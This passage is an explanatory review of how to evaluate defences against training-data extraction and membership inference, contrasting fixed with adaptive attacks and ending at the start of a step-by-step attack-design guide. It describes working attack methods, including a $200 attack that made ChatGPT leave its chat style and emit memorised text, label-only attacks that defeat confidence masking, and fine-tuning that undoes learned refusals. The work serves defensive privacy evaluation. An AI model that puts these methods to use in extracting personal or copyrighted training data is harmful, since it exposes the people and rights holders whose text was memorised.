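# Testing defences against training-data extraction: fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

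## Training-data extraction and the defences against it

Training-data extraction means getting a language model to output passages of its training text, word for word or nearly so. Large language models learn from billions or trillions of words of web pages, books and code, and sometimes from private records. Most of that text never comes back out in its original form, but some of it does. Researchers and litigants have recovered phone numbers, newspaper articles and song lyrics from models. Developers have responded with a range of defences: they delete repeated text from the data, change how the model learns, block copied output, or train the model to decline. How well these defences appear to work depends heavily on the attack that the evaluator chooses. ("Model extraction", which sounds similar, means copying a model's abilities by querying it, and is a different problem.)

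### How a training passage becomes a likely output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, describe the process for lawyers. Software splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through the layers of a neural network. The network uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "once upon a", a model with fairy tales in its training data will probably rank "time" first. A decoding rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the prompt, and the process repeats. Under greedy decoding, the rule picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Other rules draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

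The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For a prompt p and a continuation y of n tokens:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly. If a model gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.5, the chance of getting exactly that passage is about one in a thousand trillion. At 0.9 per token it is about half a percent, and at 0.99 it is about 60%. At most points, ordinary prose could sensibly continue in many ways, so a model with no special information about a passage will usually give it a tiny probability. A passage with a high probability is either very predictable, like a list of consecutive numbers, or memorised.

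A model has memorised a training text if it assigns the text unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Extraction also requires an attacker to get the model to output the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point out that a model can encode a sequence and still not reproduce it reliably under any prompt. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several definitions of memorisation, some of which require an exact copy while others accept a close one, so two published "memorisation rates" may not measure the same thing.

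Repetition is one of the main reasons a model memorises a passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the four open GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from their public training dataset. The share of passages that the models completed word for word rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence of marketing text repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web dataset.

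Larger models also complete more passages from their training data. In the GPT-Neo experiments, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of completed passages by 19 percentage points. To test whether this was only because larger models are better predictors in general, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different web dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and common phrases, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The 40% figure is not an estimate for the training data as a whole, because the sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model could complete at least 1% of the whole dataset.

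The effect of size may not carry over to fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on specialised data. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found no consistent effect of size in fine-tuning when they stopped training at the lowest error on held-out data. Memorisation grew when they trained past that point, used less data or raised the learning rate. It was also greater for details the model could not infer from the rest of the record.

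### Targeted and untargeted extraction

In targeted extraction, an attacker who already has the beginning of a text gives it to the model and checks whether the model supplies the rest. The New York Times did this in the evidence for its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the newspaper used the openings of its own articles as prompts, from a sentence to several paragraphs long, and got back hundreds of words that differed from the originals in only a few places.

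In untargeted extraction, the attacker has no particular text in mind. They generate a large amount of output and then try to identify which parts come from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises an early attack on GPT-2 that sorted the output using membership inference scores, which estimate whether a given text was in the training data. The researchers then had to confirm the candidates by hand and ended up with about 600 passages.

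That figure was low more because outputs were hard to check than because the attack was weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, ran essentially the same attack on open models with public training data, so a program could check every output against that data. From a billion tokens of output per model, they recovered between roughly 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings of training text.

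Untargeted methods can therefore produce a lot of training text, though not necessarily text that an attacker wants. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared several kinds of prompt on three open models. Prompting with ordinary sentences extracted much less training text than prompting with the true openings of training passages. Generating text with no prompt extracted about as much as the true openings in three of four comparisons, but most of it was duplicated boilerplate, which would be of little use to someone looking for a particular article or medical record.

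### The standard test

Most published figures come from a targeted test known as discoverable extraction. In its usual form it works as follows:

1. Take a 100-token passage from the training data, which is about 50 English words.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt.
3. Generate the next 50 tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extracted only if all 50 tokens match the original.
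5. Repeat this over a large sample and report the share of passages extracted.

Carlini and colleagues established the main elements of the extraction test in 2022: a true prefix, greedy decoding and an exact 50-token match. They varied the prompt length up to 450 tokens. The 50-token match length comes from Lee and colleagues, who had chosen it a year earlier as the minimum length of repeated string to delete from a dataset. In their own extraction test, Lee and colleagues used 32-token prompts and sampled the continuations at random. Nasr and colleagues later chose the same match length using a different method. They compared existing training data with news articles written after it was collected, found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that number to be safe.

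Greedy decoding with an exact match is still the most common approach in research and in developers' reports on new models, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). For the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google sampled more than 700,000 training documents and ran the test with 50-token prompts and 50-token targets. It counted both exact matches and approximate ones, in which up to 10% of the text could differ. Google used the same two categories in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), where approximate matches outnumbered exact ones by roughly 24 to 1, so an exact-match rate alone would have left out nearly all of the matches. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorisation rate and mentions only that Google DeepMind filtered the training data to reduce recitation and remove certain personal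 information.

The test is easy to run and repeat, which probably explains its popularity, but the result depends on the settings. The same GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages in the evaluation sample with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that a longer prompt reveals more only where there is more memorisation to find. Sampling many continuations instead of one, as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposed, can also raise the count, as can accepting near-verbatim matches. Matched controls, which are comparable texts from outside the training data, show how much of the count is due to predictable text.

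### Where defences act

A memorisation defence is any change to data, training, weights, decoding or outputs that aims to reduce extraction. Sorting defences by the point at which they act is useful, partly because this determines which ones remain in place when a developer publishes a model's weights.

| Where it acts | How it is meant to work | Survives publication of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
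| Data | The developer deletes repeated passages, so the model sees each one fewer times. | Yes |
| Training | A modified objective, or random noise in the updates, limits how closely the model can fit any single text. | Yes |
| Weights after training | Further training or direct edits make a finished model behave as if it had not seen certain data (unlearning). | Yes |
| Decoding | The software rules out any next token that would complete a sequence from the training data. | No |
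| Output filtering | A separate program compares the output with a database of protected texts and withholds matches. | No |
| Refusal | The model learns to decline requests for training text, or the surrounding system rejects certain prompts. | In part: learned refusals stay in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model |

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its repeated text. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens that the model generated without a prompt belonged to copied 50-token strings. Deduplication reduced this to below 0.2% and did not make the models worse at predicting new text. But Carlini and colleagues found that models still memorise some passages that appear only a few times, so deduplication cannot be a complete solution.

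The "goldfish loss", a training-time defence from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective so that the model never learns the full string. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports results for 8-billion-parameter models that had seen the same book passages 128 times. With ordinary training, most outputs scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap on which 1 is a perfect copy. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) applies the method at full scale, in open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and reports scores of about 0.18, the same as for unrelated books. Its test is broader than most because it varies the prompt length up to 5,000 tokens.

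*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) introduced MemFree, a decoding method that checks text, as the model generates it, against an index of ten-token sequences from the training data. The experiments used 50-token prompts and greedy 50-token continuations.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and threat models

These evaluations of the goldfish loss and MemFree prompt the model with training text and compare its continuation with the original. This is a fixed attack, meaning that the evaluator chooses it without regard to the defence and runs it unchanged. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator designs the attack with knowledge of the defence and revises it in response to how the defence behaves.

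ChatGPT provides an example of both. When Nasr and colleagues ran their existing attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, it appeared to have memorised almost nothing. They suspected that its training as a chat assistant was hiding the memorised text, so they designed an attack to push the model out of its chat style. Under this attack, it emitted training data 150 times as often.

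Google has since run this kind of attack on its own models, using the procedure from an earlier report. In the *Gemini 2.5* tests, the 2.5 models left their chat style about 59% of the time, and across all the models Google tested, roughly 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data. Nasr and colleagues had said their attack was specific to one model and did not work on the other production models they tried. Because the attack was adapted to ChatGPT in 2023, it was a fixed attack when Google used it on Gemini in 2025, and the low rate is weaker evidence of safety than it may look.

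Any such result also depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what access they have and how much they can spend. A newspaper can prompt a model with the openings of its own articles, but a stranger looking for phone numbers has no such text to start from. A user of a chat service usually sees only text, and the provider can limit the length of prompts, which Carlini and colleagues suggested as a way to reduce risk. Someone with the weights can read the probabilities directly and choose any decoding rule. Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to recover more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT. A defence that works against a chat user may fail against someone with the weights, so a claim that a model "resists extraction" means little unless it specifies the threat model.

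### Who relies on the results

The people whose data went into a model often have the most to lose from extraction. Organisations now fine-tune models on patient records, hiring files and student essays. In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached an invented patient identifier to each of a set of real clinical cases, fine-tuned models on them, and then asked for the diagnosis given only the identifier. A model could answer correctly only from memory or by guessing. Developers need to know about such leaks before they decide what data to use and whether to release a model.

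Extraction also matters to courts in copyright cases. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending copyright suits over generative AI. Most concern the act of training, but a newer issue is whether the model itself contains a copy of the works. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT did contain a copy of certain song lyrics, whereas an English court rejected a similar claim about the image generator Stable Diffusion. US courts have not yet ruled on the point. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. He and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. If they are right, courts will need evidence of how much effort extraction takes, and an evaluation that uses a weak attack could mislead them.

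## Why a fixed attack overstates protection

When a fixed attack recovers little training text from a defended model, either no attacker could recover much or a different attack would have recovered more. The evaluator gets the same low number in both cases, so they cannot conclude from that number alone that the defence works.

### Leakage and protection

A model's leakage, under a given threat model, is the success of the best attack that the threat model allows. If S(a, M) is the number of training texts that attack a extracts from model M, then:

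L(M) = the largest value of S(a, M) over all attacks a that the threat model allows

Nobody can calculate exactly how much training data a model leaks, because nobody can list every possible attack. An evaluator can run one or more attacks, and each result is a lower bound on the leakage. If an attack extracts five texts, the model leaks at least five.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made this argument for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They called the gap between the true risk and the risk measured with one attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They also contrasted this with ordinary machine learning, where the error rate on held-out test data is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new data. The success rate of a single attack is a biased estimate of leakage, because it can be lower than the true figure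 but not higher.

Protection is a comparison between the defended model and the same model without the defence:

True protection = 1 − L(defended) / L(undefended)

Measured protection = 1 − S(a, defended) / S(a, undefended)

A weak attack can still make this comparison correctly. If it finds half of what the best attack would find on both models, both leakage figures are too low by the same proportion, so the measured protection is correct. The measured protection is too high only when the defence weakens the fixed attack by a larger proportion than it weakens the best attack.

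For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 training texts with two attacks, and that the adaptive attack is the best one available:

| | Texts extracted, undefended | Texts extracted, defended | Measured protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Adaptive attack | 120 | 60 | 50% |

The fixed attack finds 83% of what the adaptive attack finds on the undefended model, but only 8% on the defended model. If it had found 83% on both, it would have extracted 50 texts from the defended model, and the evaluator would have reported the correct figure of 50%.

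Evaluators need to run the adaptive attack on both models. Comparing the fixed attack's 100 texts with the adaptive attack's 60 would give 40% protection, which understates the defence's effect. In a real evaluation, even the 50% would be provisional, because 120 and 60 would both be lower bounds. A better attack could raise either figure, so the true protection might be higher or lower.

Real defences show the same pattern. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that reconstruct a recognisable face from a classifier trained on photographs of that person. They made two simple changes to the attack that most recent evaluations use, replacing the function it optimises and letting it take steps ten times as large. The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right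 person, for the undefended model and four of the nine defences they tested. The protection figures come from dividing each share by the undefended model's.

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried | Protection, standard attack | Protection, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | | |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 87% | 29% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 82% | 53% |
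| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 51% | 10% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 8% | 10% |

The standard attack underestimated the leakage from every model here, including the undefended one. It greatly overstated the protection from NegLS, a defence that suppresses the gradients the attack uses to improve its reconstructions, but not the protection from BiDO, which was small under either attack.

### Tuning a defence on one attack

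The fixed attack's score equals the true leakage minus the obscurity. A developer who adjusts a defence until the score falls may have reduced the leakage, increased the obscurity, or both. The score does not show which, and defeating one known attack may well be easier than stopping a model from memorising.

Some developers build an attack into the defence. Adversarial regularisation, for example, trains a classifier alongside a model trained to predict which records were in the training data, and rewards the classifier when that model predicts wrongly. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the method and reduced the accuracy of the kind of attack it trains against to within three percentage points of chance. The defence also had some effect on attacks of a different kind, but these did significantly better, so testing only with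 the original kind would have overestimated the protection.

A developer can also do this by accident. Someone who tries twenty versions of a defence and keeps the one with the lowest score will tend to pick a version that the attack happens to work poorly against. If this is common, the defences with the best published results should lose the most protection when someone changes the attack. Smith and colleagues found that the largest increases in leakage were indeed among the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

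A fixed scoring method can also overstate protection. When Smith and colleagues gave two classifiers the same faces reconstructed from one model, one classifier recognised 43% of them and the other 90%. An evaluator who counts only exact copies of training text could similarly underestimate leakage, because a defence might change a few words in each passage and leave the rest intact.

A defence can weaken a fixed attack more than it weakens the best attack in at least three ways. It can block one route to the data and leave others open, disturb the quantity that the attack measures, or protect most records but not the most exposed ones. The literature has well-documented cases of each.

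### Blocking one route: adversarial images

The problem first became widely known through research on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Attackers usually make one by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and then changing the pixels in the most damaging direction. In the late 2010s, researchers proposed many defences that appeared to stop these attacks.

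*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Images that fooled the model still existed, and an attacker who knew about the defence could find them another way.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time with an attack that needs no gradient. It makes small random changes to an image and uses the classifier's outputs to estimate which changes would help cause a misclassification. Under this attack, the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend fell below 10%, from 75% in the original evaluation. With a second defence, which removes noise from images before classification, accuracy fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier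 on adversarial images, held up much better, with accuracy staying close to the 47% of the original test.

Uesato and colleagues credit the noise-removal defence with real progress against attackers who have no access to the model, but its accuracy fell to zero against an attacker who had access. These findings support using the defence only where the model stays private.

Researchers responded with a list of five signs that a defence was merely obscuring gradients, then began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case. The checklist had become a fixed test, with the same weakness as the attacks it was supposed to improve on.

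*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extended the argument to language models by using adaptive attacks against defences meant to stop users and hidden instructions from overriding a model's safeguards. The ChatGPT attack by Nasr and colleagues fits the same pattern. Chat training had blocked the usual way of extracting memorised text, and they found another.

### Disturbing what the attack measures: confidence masking

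A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and it tends to be more confident about records from its training data. Membership inference attacks on classifiers usually rely on this difference, so several defences alter the probabilities before anyone sees them. One of these, MemGuard, adds noise calculated to fool an attack model without changing the classifier's top choice.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues named this strategy "confidence masking" and tested it with "label-only" attacks, which ignore the probabilities. The attacker sends the classifier many slightly altered copies of a record and checks how often the label stays the same. If the label stays the same even after large changes, the record is probably far from the boundary where the classifier switches labels, and records from the training data tend to lie further from that boundary. In a simple linear model, this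 distance contains exactly the same information as the confidence score. The researchers expected this to hold approximately in neural networks, and their results suggest that it does.

In their tests, half the records came from the training data, so an attacker who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for Location, a standard benchmark dataset:

| Attack | Accuracy without MemGuard | Accuracy with MemGuard |
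|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence-based attack | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| Label-only attack | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Guess "member" whenever the label is correct | 72.1% | 72.1% |

MemGuard removes all of the leakage when measured with the standard attack, but none when measured with the label-only attack. The label-only attacker succeeded with less information than the standard attacker, who saw the probabilities and was misled by them. On another dataset, one version of the label-only attack matched the best confidence-based attack with about 2,500 queries per record, at a cost of roughly 25 cents.

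Choquette-Choo and colleagues traced the original error to MemGuard's developers tuning their attack on models without MemGuard. The attack therefore relied on high confidence, which MemGuard hid. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that Song and Mittal also got past MemGuard using attacks based on simple metrics.

The attack in the last row of the table guesses "member" whenever the classifier gives the right label. It is about the simplest attack possible, yet it scored 72.1% on the defended model. If a more sophisticated attack scores lower, that attack is flawed and its result understates the leakage. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend this comparison for detecting confidence masking. An evaluator of a language model could similarly run a few crude attacks alongside the main one and check whether any do better.

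### Leaving the most exposed records unprotected

Some models leak a lot about a few records and very little about the rest. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that this can happen even in models that do not overfit, meaning they perform about as well on new data as on their training data. An evaluation that averages over all records can miss this leakage.

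*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise, which completely exposes that person and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attacker's true-positive rate could exceed the false-positive rate by no more than 1 in 50,000, so the defence would pass. Adding records would make it look even safer, although the exposed person would be no better protected.

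They then looked for the same effect in 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is the share of training images that the attacker correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. The rate was 4% on average across all the images, but 99.9% for the most exposed one. Reporting only the average would therefore greatly understate the risk to that image.

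Most evaluators cannot train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues instead use canaries, which are records deliberately added to the training data to measure their leakage. Their canaries imitate the most exposed records. For an ordinary classifier, a good canary is an image with a random wrong label, such as a frog labelled "truck". The classifier cannot infer the wrong label from other images, so if it predicts that label confidently, it must have memorised the label.

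The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of canary. Picking 500 images at random would have given about 4%, the same as the average. Even the 500 most exposed images gave only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. The wrongly labelled images came close to the rate for the most exposed image, using 64 models instead of 20,000.

### Five defences retested

Aerni and colleagues used this method to retest five defences on CIFAR-10. It is the clearest controlled demonstration of the problem, because they kept the dataset the same throughout and required every defended model to reach at least 88% accuracy. The defences were:

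- **HAMP**, which trains the model to be less confident and then randomises the confidence scores it gives out, keeping only the order of the labels.
- **RelaxLoss**, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely by pushing the training error back up whenever it falls below a set level.
- **SELENA**, which trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. A final "student" model learns about each image only from teachers that did not train on it.
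- **Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD)**, which trains a student model on synthetic images and a teacher's answers, so that the student never sees the real data.
- **Self-supervised learning**, which learns most of what it needs from images without labels. It is not strictly a privacy defence, but the researchers included it to see how a standard attack copes with an unusual training method.

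For each defence they trained 64 models. Each of the 500 canaries went into the training data of exactly half of them, and the other 49,500 images went into all of them. Each model took a turn as the target, while the attacker used the remaining 63 for comparison. The basic attack, known as LiRA, looks at how confident the comparison models are about a record when they have trained on it and when they have not, and then checks which group the target model resembles. (Some of this literature uses "adaptive" in a different sense. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), an adaptive attacker is one who can train comparison models after learning which records to test, whether or not there is a defence.)

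Aerni and colleagues changed the attack when LiRA did not suit a defence. HAMP hides the model's confidence, so they used a label-only attack, which checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 altered versions of each image. On ordinary images, its true-positive rate against HAMP was almost three times LiRA's 2.1%. For self-supervised learning, they attacked the part of the model that had learned from unlabelled images. This raised the rate from 2.0% to 23.6% with MoCo, one of the two training methods they tried. That attack needs access to the model's internals, and an attacker who could see only the final output reached 3.6%.

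They kept LiRA for the other three defences and changed only the canaries. They tried but failed to build a stronger attack on DFKD. The increases for these three therefore come entirely from testing different records.

The attack on SELENA needed the most thought. SELENA's designers had proved that someone who queries its group of teachers only on a given image learns nothing about whether that image was in the training data. But the proof does not cover queries on similar images. Suppose the data contains a picture of a cat labelled "dog" and a near-duplicate with the correct label. When the student trains on the near-duplicate, it may learn from teachers that were trained on the mislabelled picture, and so pick up the wrong label. Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with conflicting labels in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's designers had thought such pairs were unlikely to exist. Canaries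 with wrong labels gave a true-positive rate of 13.8%, and adding duplicates raised it to 52.7%.

The table shows the main results. All rates are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the accuracy column is from the models with canaries.

| Model | LiRA on ordinary images | Adapted attack and canaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
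| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for privacy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |

DFKD had looked like the most private of the five defences but turned out to be the second least private, after RelaxLoss. These results show that a visual difference between synthetic and training images is a poor guide to privacy, though some researchers had given it as one reason to consider DFKD private.

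Compared with the undefended model, the defences show more mixed results than the raw increases suggest. DFKD's protection fell from 90% to 28%, HAMP's fell only from 84% to about 72%, and SELENA's hardly changed, at 49% and 47%. The 47% overstates SELENA's protection, because the attack depends on both copies of a canary being in the training data, and each duplicate was there only half the time. When the researchers put a duplicate of every canary in every model's training data, the true-positive rate reached 99.7%. The second evaluation also used different records and, in some cases, a different attack, so the percentages reflect both changes.

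The last two rows of the table are for DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each record and adds random noise. Developers normally use it to guarantee privacy mathematically, though it lowers accuracy somewhat. Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that the guarantee became meaningless, and treated the method as a defence without a proof. It still protected records much better than the other five defences. At about 88% model accuracy, the attack's true-positive rate against DP-SGD was roughly a tenth of its rate against HAMP, the best of those five. DP-SGD's measured protection rose slightly under the stronger evaluation.

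None of the five original evaluations had compared its defence with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate, so DP-SGD had looked worse than it was. However, Aerni and colleagues knew of no better attack than LiRA on a finished DP-SGD model, so 2.7% and 9.5% are lower bounds, like the other figures. Tuning DP-SGD for still more accuracy gained less than one percentage point and raised the true-positive rate to 63.2%.

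### What carries over to text

These were membership inference attacks on small image classifiers, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how much text a language model would reproduce. Extraction is also harder than membership inference. An attacker may be able to tell that a document was in the training data but unable to get the model to output it.

The original evaluations went wrong for reasons that also apply to text. Language models memorise unevenly. A model cannot complete most passages in a large random sample of its training data, so a defence could lower the overall extraction rate and have no effect on the few documents that matter most. An evaluator should therefore examine the most exposed texts separately, and consider which texts those would be under the particular defence. SELENA's near-duplicates have a counterpart in web data, where the same article may appear on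 several sites with small differences. A defence that treats each copy as a separate document might protect none of them.

Canaries also work in text, although text has no exact equivalent of a wrongly labelled image. The closest is probably a detail that the model could not have guessed, like the invented patient identifiers in the fine-tuning experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. Canaries should not resemble one another too closely. Aerni and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on many pictures of boats on land will learn that boats can be on land, and can then label the pictures correctly without memorising each one. Similarly, a language model trained on hundreds of canaries in one format may learn the format. The cost of repeated training is a greater obstacle, because training 64 versions of a model is realistic for a small fine-tuning project but not for a large model trained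 from scratch.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens for a language model, provide more direct evidence. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a large collection of text, and a string of characters gets its own token only if it is common enough. An unusual string that appears often on one website and has its own token therefore suggests that the site was in the collection. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, tested on 4,133 websites whether the vocabulary reveals which sites were included.

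Without a defence, the attack had an AUC of 0.822. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen site from the collection than to one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Removing the tokens most distinctive of the sites in the collection reduced the same attack's AUC to 0.548, which would normally count as a success for the defence.

However, the signal returned when the attackers changed what they measured. Looking at a broader range of rare tokens raised the score to 0.653. A third version of the attack exploited the removal itself. When a tokenizer loses a token, it has to split the affected strings into smaller pieces, and this happens most on the sites that used them. Measuring this fragmentation gave a score of 0.694. If we count only the part of each score above chance, the protection was 85% as measured by the original attack and 40%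 as measured by the best one.

Jain and colleagues found similar problems with other defences. Randomising the order in which the tokenizer builds its tokens did little, because the information was not in the order. Limiting how much each site could contribute looked very effective with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, where the best attack scored 0.523. With 200,000 tokens, which is closer to the size developers use, the best score rose to 0.725. Deleting rare tokens did lower the best score to 0.591, but only when about 115,000 tokens were removed.

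The best attack also depended on the measure. With a milder version of that deletion, the new attack had the higher AUC, but an older one identified more sites at a false-positive rate of 1%. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have underestimated the leakage on one of the two measures. The study covers only one type of tokenizer and one dataset, and it concerns membership rather than extraction.

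### Users who do not adapt

A developer might object that it is unreasonable to judge a product by what a determined expert could do to it, because ordinary users do not design attacks. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is not trying to recover training data.

This is a fair point if the developer's claim is about accidental reproduction, meaning how often a model outputs training text when nobody is trying to extract it. A fixed test can support that claim if it resembles ordinary use. The standard test of discoverable extraction doesn't resemble ordinary use, since few people begin a conversation with 50 tokens of a training document. A sample of real requests would be better. The developer would also need to consider scale. If one response in a million contains a memorised passage, a service that gives a billion responses will reproduce memorised passages in about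 a thousand of them.

A test that uses only a fixed attack cannot support a claim that a model resists extraction, because a newspaper preparing a lawsuit, or someone looking for personal data to sell, will try other methods when the first one fails.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) make a stronger version of the objection in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. They argue that membership inference attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using them to measure privacy can exaggerate the risk. Developers may then adopt stronger defences than they need, making their models less useful. This is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a high score. The attackers in the CIFAR-10 experiments could train 63 comparison models and knew nearly all of the training data, although Aerni and colleagues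 found that this knowledge of the data made little difference.

But this argument supports choosing a realistic threat model, not using a fixed attack within it. If the realistic attacker has a chat window and $200, the evaluator should look for the best attack possible with those resources. Assuming that the attacker will not know about the defence is risky, because developers often publish their methods and users can learn a lot from how a system responds. Once one person has adapted an attack and published it, others can also run it without understanding the defence.

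## Designing an adaptive attack step by step

Many attempts at an adaptive attack are not adapted enough. By 2020, developers were using adaptive attacks to evaluate nearly all new defences against adversarial images. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them using existing techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how their own defence differed. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting an attack always takes careful tuning by hand. However, the steps come in much the same order each time, and that order also applies to language models.

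### Step 1: Fix the threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a threat model state the attacker's goal as well as their knowledge, access and budget. In extraction, the goal might be to recover any training text, a particular newspaper article, or one person's phone number. Each goal needs its own test, because a defence that breaks up long passages may do little to protect something as short as a phone number.

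The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence that depends on secrecy may fail without warning. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests assuming at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

A defence may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key. The 2019 guide allows this if the defender can easily replace the secret when it leaks and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Some secrets in language-model defences would be hard to replace. For example, a developer could use a secret key to decide which tokens to leave out of training, but replacing a leaked key would mean retraining the model.

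Access varies more for language models than for most software:

| Access | Who typically has it | What it adds for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Users of a chat product | Repeated attempts with different prompts |
| Token probabilities | Customers of some programming interfaces | A way to rank possible continuations |
| Control of sampling | Customers of many programming interfaces | Many varied continuations of one prompt |
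| Fine-tuning | Customers of fine-tuning services | Further training, which can undo learned refusals |
| Weights | Anyone who downloads an open model | Everything above, any decoding rule, and the model's internal calculations |
| Several versions | Users of a model family, or of successive releases | Text that one version does not output may come from another |

The budget includes queries, computing time and the work of checking the results. It should reflect what a real attacker could spend, but evaluators often set it too low. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. Making an attack ten times slower gives little protection. The extraction from ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues cost about $200, and a newspaper preparing a lawsuit could easily pay ten times as much.

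Once the threat model is fixed, the evaluator has to stay within it. If a developer claimed only that chat users could not extract training text, extracting it with access to the weights does not refute that claim, although the result is still useful for understanding the model.

### Step 2: Reproduce the fixed attack without the defence

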